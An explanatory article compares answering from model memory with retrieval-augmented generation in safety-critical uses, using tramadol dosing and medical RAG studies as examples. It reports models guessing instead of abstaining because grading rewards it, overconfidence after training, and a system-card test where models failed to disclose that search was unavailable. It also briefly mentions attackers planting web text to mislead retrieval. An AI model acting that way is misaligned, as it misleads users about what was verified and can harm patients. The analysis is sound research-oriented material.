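# Should safety-critical AI answer from memory or from sources it can cite?

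## Two places an AI system can keep its facts

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a factual question from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. This is called parametric recall, or recall from memory. Alternatively, software can fetch passages from a collection of documents and give them to the model with the question, so that the answer can cite them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The choice matters most in safety-critical uses, defined here as those where a wrong answer can injure someone, lose a legal case or trigger a harmful action. The usual engineering definition is narrower and covers death, injury and physical damage.

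Suppose a pharmacist asks for the maximum daily dose of tramadol, an opioid painkiller, for an adult with poor kidney function. The patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, is 25 mL/min. A model answering from memory might write, "200 mg a day, with 12 hours between doses." A system with retrieval might write the same sentence and add a link to section 2.3 of the drug's label. In this case, the label supports the answer. RemedyRepack's *Tramadol Hydrochloride Tablets* (2026), the label of a 50 mg tablet sold in the United States, sets that limit for all patients whose clearance is below 30 mL/min.

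Both answers are right, but only the cited one comes with a quick way to check it. A wrong answer from memory would look just as credible. The label's general maximum is 400 mg a day, so a model that gave that more familiar number would give double this patient's limit, and too much tramadol can fatally slow breathing.

Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, scored 1,600 answers from four chatbots about medication for 100 elderly patients. For three of the four chatbots, answer quality fell as kidney function declined, though the correlations were modest (0.22 to 0.36 in absolute value). The answers date from October 2024, and current models are much stronger.

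Training adjusts a model's weights using huge amounts of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The weights end up encoding facts from the text, but not as entries that anyone can look up, and usually without a trace of which document they came from. The text stops at some date, the training cutoff, and the weights then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. The version of GPT-4o that Barbonus and colleagues tested had a cutoff of October 2023. Tramadol's boxed warning, the most prominent safety notice on a US drug label, changed in October 2025, so a model with an earlier cutoff cannot have learned the new text from training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model also cannot answer questions about a client's private files if it never trained on them.

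### How retrieval works

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave RAG its name. It contrasted parametric memory (the weights) with non-parametric memory (a searchable store of text outside the model). The store was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model had 400 million weights, tiny by current standards, but the basic steps of RAG have changed little since.

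Before anyone asks a question, the system splits its corpus, the documents it can draw on, into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector. Lewis and colleagues, for example, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A vector is a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, so passages with similar meanings lie close together.

When a question arrives, a component called the retriever turns it into a vector too and looks for the nearest passages. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector A and a passage's vector B:

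similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps a passage from scoring highly just because its vector is long. Many systems combine this search with older keyword matching, which Tang and colleagues consider safer for rare strings such as proper names and identifiers.

The best passages then go to the model, which generates the answer. In one version of the 2020 system, the model worked out how likely an answer was given each passage separately, and the system added up the results:

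p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the highest-ranked passages, so an answer does well if the passages the retriever scores highest make it likely. The simpler default today is to paste all the passages into one prompt. The prompt usually also includes instructions to answer only from those passages, cite them, and abstain (say that it cannot answer) if they do not contain the answer.

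Any of these steps can lose the fact that matters. In the full label that accompanies the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Ultram, a brand of tramadol, section 2.1 gives the 400 mg ceiling without mentioning kidneys, and the kidney limit appears in section 2.3. If the retriever returns only section 2.1, the model may answer "400 mg a day" and cite the label accurately. That answer is grounded, because the passage supports it, but it is not correct for this patient. The "200 mg" answer that the model wrote from memory was correct but not grounded. Researchers call either failure a "hallucination", so a hallucination rate means little without a definition of the term.

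Splitting can cause the same mistake inside a single section. In RemedyRepack's section 2.3, more than 100 words separate the first mention of the 400 mg ceiling from the kidney limit, so 100-word passages would not contain both. The retriever can also fetch the wrong product's label. According to the Texas Vendor Drug Program's *Dosing in Renal and Hepatic Impairment*, a patient with clearance below 30 mL/min can take up to 200 mg a day of immediate-release tramadol but should not take the extended-release form.

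*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on answering from memory, answering with a search tool and staying within a supplied document. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the newer Gemini 3 Pro at staying within the document, 74.2% to 69.0%, but scored 13 points lower at answering from memory. The tests use different questions, so the gap between a model's memory score and its search score does not measure how much search improves its answers.

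### The argument for citable retrieval

Some of the clearest arguments for retrieval come from law, where courts have sanctioned attorneys for filing briefs that cited cases a chatbot had invented. Zhang, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, an article in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, compares training to video compression, which keeps the outline but loses fine detail. The model therefore "remembers the concept but loses the receipt". Retrieval keeps the source, giving the user what Zhang calls a "functional audit trail". Johnston, in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, adds that an operator can update a database frequently, while the expense of training limits how often a model can be updated.

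Ordinary prose, which makes up much of what models learn from, also appears to be short on safety facts. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) examined texts about 574 drugs. Wikipedia articles named about 20% of the sampled conditions that a drug treats, but only 10% of the conditions that make it dangerous to take. Models showed a similar gap. Increasing model size from 0.5 to 14 billion weights raised accuracy by 18.3 points on what drugs treat and 5.0 points on who must avoid them. Looking up the safety questions in official labels raised accuracy by 15.8 points when the label stated the fact. These models are small, and larger ones may have learned many of the missing facts, but they too learn partly from prose with this imbalance.

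The full argument that citable retrieval is safer has five premises:

1. Retrieval makes answers correct more often.
2. The cited passage supports the claim attached to it.
3. The passage shaped the answer. The model did not answer from memory and attach the citation afterwards.
4. The sources are current, and nobody has corrupted them.
5. A person will read the sources and catch errors.

The argument depends more on some premises than on others. Even if retrieval does not make answers more accurate, it may still be safer because readers catch more of the mistakes. That requires both premises 2 and 5, since even an accurate citation doesn't help readers catch mistakes if nobody opens it. Premise 3 matters most for correction, because fixing the document will not fix an answer the model gave from memory. As for premise 4, every page of the FDA's February 2023 copy of the Ultram label carries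 a warning that it may not be the latest approved version.

Zhang treats premises 2 and 3 as nearly guaranteed by the design, arguing that the prompt forces the model to tie each sentence to a passage or else reply that it does not know. This is too strong, because the instruction is only more text in the prompt and the model still produces its answer with the same weights. On one set of test questions, the system that Lewis and colleagues built answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, and the system was not told to rely only on them, but the result suggests that memory contributed to RAG answers from the start. Zhang is more cautious about the first premise, conceding that a bad search leads to a "Grounded Hallucination", an accurate summary of the wrong document, and that professionals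 still have to verify the output.

### The case for answering from memory

One argument for memory is that strong models already store many facts. Gemini 3 Pro, now a year old, answered 76.4% of the memory questions in a test by Cheng and colleagues, who chose the questions for their difficulty. Retrieval adds less as that store grows. In *NanoKnow* (2026), supplying a passage that contained the answer multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest of three research models and by 1.9 for the largest. But 1.9 is still a large gain, and all three models were small.

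Retrieval can also spoil answers that the model would have got right. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) separates the questions that a model could answer alone from those it could not. When the researchers added passages from an imperfect search, a model with 7 billion weights gained 8.0 points on the questions it had missed and lost 51.2 points on the ones it had answered. It had missed 81.5% of the questions, so the net effect was:

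(0.815 × 8.0) − (0.185 × 51.2) ≈ −3.0 points

At these rates, retrieval helps overall only if the model can answer fewer than about 14% of the questions without it. Even passages chosen because they contained the answer lowered the model's score by 41.6 points on the questions it had answered without retrieval.

This probably overstates the problem for current systems. The score on the "known" questions started at 100% by construction, so it could only fall. The test also required an exact match, so some of the lost points may be right answers in different words. The larger model lost less than the one with 1.5 billion weights (51.2 points against 64.0), and the loss may be much smaller still in the strongest models.

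*IRB* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were better at ignoring irrelevant passages. But when given relevant passages, models that could detect a question's false premise from memory tended to attempt an answer anyway. For example, a pharmacist might ask for the maximum dose of extended-release tramadol in severe kidney disease, which falsely assumes that some dose is safe.

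A system that searches the open web may read text that an attacker has planted to mislead it. A model that answers from memory avoids this risk when it answers, although an attacker may have planted text in its training data earlier. Citations may also make readers less careful, since a dose with a link to the drug's label can look as if someone has already checked it. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk with the equations that chatbots offer in support of a dose, which can convince a hurried reader even when the arithmetic is wrong.

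### Why product comparisons rarely settle the question

Most current products mix the two designs. Some retrieve documents for every question. In others, which Tang and colleagues call agentic, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. An agentic chatbot may answer one dosing question from memory and the next from the web. The decision to search can be wrong, because models are poor at predicting whether they can answer correctly from memory.

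This makes comparisons hard to interpret, as the study by Hambrick and colleagues shows. Between July and September 2025, six investigators asked six chatbots for antibiotic doses for three hypothetical patients with kidney failure. They compared the answers with a consensus they had drawn from the literature.

| Chatbot | Agreement with the literature | Answers that cited sources |
|---|---|---|
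| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 18 of 18 |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 15 of 18 |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 14 of 18 |
| Claude | 69.3% | 6 of 18 |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 14 of 18 |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 6 of 18 |

OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians, did best and always cited real sources, but this doesn't establish that retrieval made the difference. Perplexity's sources were also all real and relevant to the patient, yet it agreed with the literature no more often than Claude, which cited sources in only a third of its answers. The products differ in both their models and how they search, so the table can't show how much each contributed. The sample is also small, with only 18 answers per product.

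*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a nearly pure retrieval design, in which small models are trained on anonymised text so that they learn few facts. Without documents, one with 3 billion weights answered 3.8% of the questions on a standard test of factual recall, against 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart. With documents, the knowledgeless models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than ordinary models' confidence did.

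A cleaner comparison keeps the model and questions the same and changes only whether the model receives passages, as Rayeed and colleagues did in part of their study. Even then, a score for the final answer alone doesn't show whether the retriever failed to find a passage or the model received it but didn't use it.

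## How models recall facts, and where recall fails

A language model stores a fact such as the tramadol limit across many weights, and each weight helps encode many facts. This happens because each training step slightly adjusts a large share of the weights. Even so, researchers can show that some parts of a model matter more than others for recalling a given fact.

A model recalls a fact by calculating an answer from the words of the question, so it may produce the fact under one wording and miss it under another. The proposed causes of hallucination listed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) include an extreme case of this, the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A model that had only read sentences like "Ultram contains tramadol" might correctly name the drug in Ultram but fail to name Ultram when asked for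 a brand of tramadol.

The calculation produces an answer even when the model did not learn the fact in training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Facts in a model's weights are usually stored without a source, so a model working from memory generates a reference the same way it generates the answer. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web, and each gave a different wrong title.

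### Rare facts

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in a large set. Models answered much more accurately when a question had many relevant documents. *RPDR* (2026) cites this work as evidence that even scaled-up models struggle to memorise facts that rarely appear in training.

Mallen and colleagues found a similar pattern the same year, using Wikipedia page views to measure the popularity of each question's subject. Retrieval helped models answer questions about obscure subjects but sometimes misled them about popular ones. They therefore proposed retrieving only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold.

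This policy can fail on safety-critical questions because a well-known subject can have little-known facts. Tramadol is a common drug, so a popularity rule might have the model answer the pharmacist's question from memory, even though far fewer texts mention the kidney limit than the general maximum. *RPDR* also notes that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. Answering "400 mg" for the patient with poor kidney function would be such a mistake.

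More recent models still show the pattern, though to different degrees. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 subjects into three levels of popularity, using the number of statements about each one in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It measured precision (how much of what a model stated was correct) and recall (how many of the known facts it produced). From the least to the most popular subjects, DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose from 37.4% to 48.0% and its recall from 35.4% to 47.2%. Llama 4 Scout's recall was about 9% at every level, but this is weak evidence that popularity has stopped mattering, because a model that produces so few facts about even the most popular subjects has little room to do worse on obscure ones.

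*TailNLG* (2026) found that models were also less certain when writing about obscure subjects, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. The models were turning database entries into sentences, so this is evidence more about uncertainty than about recall. Larger models may narrow the gap only slowly. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the gains from scale are uneven, and learning a rare fact often takes disproportionately more data than learning a common one.

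### Why training leaves a floor under errors

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) gave a mathematical reason to expect errors on rare facts. Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to cover prompts, as well as answers of "I don't know". The argument concerns base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to act as assistants.

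The argument starts by comparing writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a model trains on text in which every stated birthday is correct. A researcher then makes a test that is half true birthday statements and half randomly chosen false ones. The researcher classifies a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements.

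Suppose 30% of the false statements pass. Each has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than 30% of what the model writes. But false statements are only half of the test, so these mistakes add just 15 points to the judge's error rate. The writing error is therefore at least about twice the judging error. True statements that fail the test have a similar effect, because the probability they should have had goes largely to false statements. The full result is:

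writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. For birthdays V/E is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's writing that passes the test and the share of real text that does. Training normally keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down.

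Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that was missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often that happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people who appear only once, then roughly 20% of further statements will be about people who have not appeared at all, so a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts seen once are used to estimate how many others the model never saw, so the result doesn't mean that the model forgets them.

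The exact bound includes some corrections:

error ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, W is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20%, W at 364 and N at 100 million, the floor is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18.0%, minus δ. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the floor falls to 7.7%, minus δ, so the simple "20%" version is approximately right only with a lot of training data.

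The floor on error rates doesn't apply to every kind of fact. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in training text. Drug doses are also less arbitrary than birthdays. A model could infer that a patient with failing kidneys needs a lower dose of a drug cleared by the kidneys, though it might not be able to infer the figure of 200 mg. On the other hand, the proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and the errors in real text could push error rates above the floor.

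Kalai and colleagues themselves give the most important reply, which is that the floor does not apply to a model that abstains. They describe a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates. It does not match the distribution of ordinary text, as the proof requires of a base model, but a medical assistant does not need to. Training after the base stage can also move a model toward this behavior.

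Some theoretical results are less encouraging. For any hallucination rate above zero, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection of languages for which no system can get below that rate, however little of the language it produces. But these languages are artificial, and the theory requires a system to keep producing statements, while a chatbot can say that it doesn't know.

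### Why grading rewards guessing

Abstaining avoids the floor, but finished models still make up answers. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is 10% sure of a dose gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so the best strategy is never to abstain. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rank it below an answer containing false statements.

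The proof identifies only the best strategy for a given scoring rule. It doesn't establish how strongly benchmark scores shape training, and developers have other reasons to reduce errors, such as user complaints.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question's instructions and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect this score if it answers:

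p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering scores above zero on average, and so beats abstaining, exactly when the model's probability of being right, p, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure should abstain, because answering would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. If it is 80% sure, it should answer, because it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and answering when 80% sure would lose one point on average. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case where t = 0.

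A hospital could set the threshold t by weighing the harm of a wrong dose against the harm of no answer. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the application and the user. They suggest stating explicit thresholds instead, even somewhat arbitrary ones, and checking whether a model's behaviour changes with them.

### What current models know without searching

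*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. Its original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including health and law, and models had to answer without search tools. The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses as much as a right one gains, so a model can expect to raise its score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above just 50%.

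When the testing company Artificial Analysis launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net score was 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. The company then removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon led the revised test in early November with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

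Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis gives a "hallucination rate" of 11%, defined as wrong answers divided by all the answers that were not fully correct. If a is the percentage it got right, then:

a − 0.11 × (100 − a) = 54

This gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. The table shows how the two models would score if a wrong answer carried a larger penalty (figures are rounded).

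| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Abstained or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 0 (t = 0) | 68 | 59 |
| Score if it costs 1 (t = 0.5) | 46 | 54 |
| Score if it costs 3 (t = 0.75) | 2 | 45 |
| Score if it costs 9 (t = 0.9) | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 recalls more facts than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it gives nearly five times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon would be the safer model to use without retrieval where a wrong answer is much worse than none. The comparison may be unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have abstained more often if its instructions had mentioned the 9-point penalty for a wrong answer.

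Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, showed the same tendency, ranking first for accuracy on the benchmark but 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports that when answering without search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The net score hardly changed, so a buyer who looked only at that number would miss the increase in errors.

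A low hallucination rate can also be misleading, because a model can achieve one by declining almost every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original version of the benchmark, at 1%.

Other benchmarks also show models recalling more. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual answers from memory, rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy alone doesn't separate wrong answers from declined questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports unsure answers separately for 100Q-Hard, a set of hard questions. The model was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong.

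These benchmarks use difficult questions, so models presumably make fewer errors in everyday use. But safety-critical questions are often difficult in the same way, because their answers depend on an exact figure or an exception that few texts mention.

### What changes when search is on

The most direct figures come from developers who test the same model with and without search. For GPT-5.2, now about a year old, OpenAI found incorrect information in up to 5.8% of responses with browsing on and 10.9% with it off, according to the news report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Search cut the share of faulty responses by a little under half. This supports the first premise of the case for retrieval, that it makes answers correct more often, but the figures count all errors alike, whether a wrong date or a wrong dose.

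Better models seem to make fewer errors both when they search and when they answer from memory. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search part of Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark and 35% lower on the memory part, though the two parts use different questions.

A system with search can also answer from memory without the user knowing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model received a task that would normally require search, but the search tool was unavailable. OpenAI counted how often the model's final message failed to mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A pharmacist who believes the system has checked the label may trust an unsupported dose more than one from a chatbot known to have no search.

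The same document reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models. OpenAI chose these conversations because they tend to cause errors, so the results don't show how often errors occur in ordinary use.

### Can a model tell when it needs to search?

If models could detect when their memory was unreliable, a system could answer from memory when that was safe and retrieve sources for the rest. The component that makes this choice, called a router, could save time and avoid some cases where a bad passage turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

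GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, according to a chart that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. When it gave an option a 70% probability, that option was right about 70% of the time. Calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some responses over others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models now systematically overestimate their chance of being right, partly because training on human ratings rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct.

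A router can also ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. If the model gives three different birthdays for the same person, that is a clear sign of guessing. Comparing answers works less well when the model has learned the wrong fact, or a common fact that doesn't fit the case. For example, a model that associates tramadol with 400 mg could give that figure every time.

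Abstention is also an imperfect signal. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the wording of a prompt can make a model abstain on questions it could answer. Its tests included science questions that three leading models otherwise got right 93.8% to 98.8% of the time. Unnecessary abstention does little harm in a router, since it only causes an extra search. The dangerous mistake is when the model answers but should have abstained. On the AA-Omniscience figures above, a router that searched only when the model abstained would let through about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions from Claude Fable 5.1, and about 5 from Gemini 4 Carbon.

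Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, built a more careful router around Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The system works in stages:

1. It drafts an answer from memory, splits the draft into separate claims and scores its confidence in them. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 70, it returns the draft without searching.
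2. Otherwise it searches trusted sources for the subject, such as medical or legal databases, and discards passages that don't seem relevant.
3. It writes a new answer and checks each claim against the passages. If the support is too weak, it tries the open web.
4. If that fails too, it apologises and gives no answer.

The researchers tested the router on 650 questions. A larger model from another family compared its answers with those Llama gave from memory alone. It preferred the router's answers in 83.7% of comparisons on questions about who held a role at a given time, and in 78.0% on questions about global statistics. These gains are large, but Llama has a weak memory. They also come from the whole system, including the searching and checking, so they don't show that the confidence score sent the right questions to search.

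The system also had a persistent problem with false premises, often answering as if they were true. Like any router that relies on confidence, its first stage risks sending a wrong answer straight to the user, without a document or citation, when that answer scores above the threshold.

Confidence is especially unhelpful when a fact has changed, because a model can be fully confident in the old answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models abstain when they should, counts a question as unanswerable if the right answer has changed since the model's training cutoff. A model that is unsure about a dosing question has good reason to search, but confidence is a poor reason to skip the search. It is safer to search for any type of question where an error could do serious harm.

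Memory still matters under that rule, because a model needs some knowledge to search well. When Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark, it gave the example of a question about "MCP" that clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that has never learned the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find pages about the wrong thing.

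## Whether retrieval makes medical answers more accurate

The first premise of the argument for citable sources is that models answer correctly more often when they use retrieval. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* by giving GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B the same 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half were real questions from patients, and half were long case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the 800 answers and the retrieved passages. Both models did slightly worse with retrieval.

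The system was typical of medical research at the time. Kim and colleagues reviewed 29 papers and chose the most common retriever, MedCPT. It searched PubMed (a database of biomedical articles), clinical guidelines, textbooks, Wikipedia and a collection of reference articles for clinicians. The model then received the 16 highest-ranked passages.

### Where the evidence was lost

Each question came with a list of about ten must-have statements, the facts that a correct answer needs. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of these statements. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 were. Together, the passages supported 33% of the must-have statements. The figure was 40% for patients' questions but 26% for the exam-style cases, whose many clinical details can lead a search to the wrong passages.

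The models also chose poorly among the passages they received. Only 41% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 43% and 28%. Llama also cited many sources that were not among its passages, and the researchers could not confirm that most of these existed.

With retrieval, the share of answers containing no factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Answers contained about 20 statements on average, and a single error failed the whole answer. The share of individual statements that were accurate fell by less than 2 percentage points for both models. GPT-4o's six-point drop is a difference of 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on which statements were true. The results are therefore better evidence that retrieval did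 not help than that it made answers less accurate.

The completeness of the answers, meaning how many of the must-have statements they included, shows more clearly what went wrong. The table breaks this down by what happened to the supporting passage.

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B without retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
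| Found and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Found but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Not found | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when the system found the right passage and the model cited it. Otherwise, the models left out facts they had included when answering from memory. About two-thirds of the must-have statements had no supporting passage, so the losses outweighed the gains.

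Statements that cited irrelevant passages were also more often false, especially those from the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its statements were correct 93.8% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.5% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Some of this gap may be because searches fail more often on hard questions, which models are more likely to get wrong anyway.

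Retrieved passages can mislead a model. When a patient asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, GPT-4o with retrieval wrongly answered 400 mg, probably because several of the retrieved studies had used that as a standard single dose. In another case, GPT-4o alone correctly judged a hormone level of 28 ng/mL to be normal, but with retrieval it called the level abnormal after reading a passage that gave an upper limit of 25 for a different context. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever found pages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B described her. Any reader would notice that mistake, but the first two are more dangerous because they rely on plausible numbers from real medical sources.

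### How much better searching helps

Kim and colleagues then tried two improvements. First, they had the model draft an answer from memory and used the draft as the search query. This raised the share of passages that an automated check classified as relevant from 13% to 32%. Second, they used a small model, trained on the experts' judgements, to remove irrelevant passages before the rest went to the main model.

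Combining the two improvements worked well for the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. On MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, it scored 67.2% without retrieval, 66.0% with 16 unfiltered passages and 76.2% with both improvements. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 and 6.6 points on two harder sets of questions, but did not improve significantly on three sets where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

These are the best results from six settings for the number of passages retrieved, so a hospital that picked one setting in advance might gain less. The largest gain was 12.0 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, but ordinary retrieval with 32 passages had already raised that score by 9.2 points without the improvements.

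When a model drafts an answer before searching, retrieval depends on its memory. If the draft names the wrong disease, the search may return good evidence about that disease, and the model may become less likely to correct its mistake.

### Newer models

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, with five models, ten sets of questions and four corpora. Retrieval typically changed scores by only 1 to 2 points. The models had up to 72 billion weights, but like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, they date from 2024, so the study doesn't test whether the problem persists in current models.

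The measurements may also be unreliable. For open-ended questions, the main score measured how closely the wording matched a reference answer, so an answer with the wrong dose could still score well. On the Indian entrance-exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.8% without retrieval, against 52.8% in the test by Kim and colleagues. Different samples of questions seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

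*When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested newer models on clinical questions that guidelines don't cover, and retrieval helped far more. The table compares scores with no report, with the top report from a keyword search, and with the report known to be the right one.

| Model | No report | Top search result | Right report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0 | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
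| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6 | 68.5 | 86.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.1 | 59.0 | 78.7 |

All four models gained 20 to 22 points from one search result, including GPT-5.2, which was the strongest without help. GPT-5.2 scored 12.8 points higher with the right report than with imperfect search, but still fell about 10 points short of a perfect score. These conditions favour retrieval because a right report existed, but a hospital's own collection might not contain one.

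Newer models may also be less likely to be misled by bad passages. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from memory on scientific questions with noisy search results. This may protect accuracy, but it weakens the third premise, that the cited passage shaped the answer.

### General models against clinical products

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two products that retrieve medical sources, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The tests included 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against criteria written by physicians.

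The researchers also collected 100 questions that clinicians had asked a GPT chatbot at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Three of twelve clinicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written it. The study's *Peer Review File* gives the average ratings, and EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the HealthBench scores.

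| System | HealthBench | Clinicians' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

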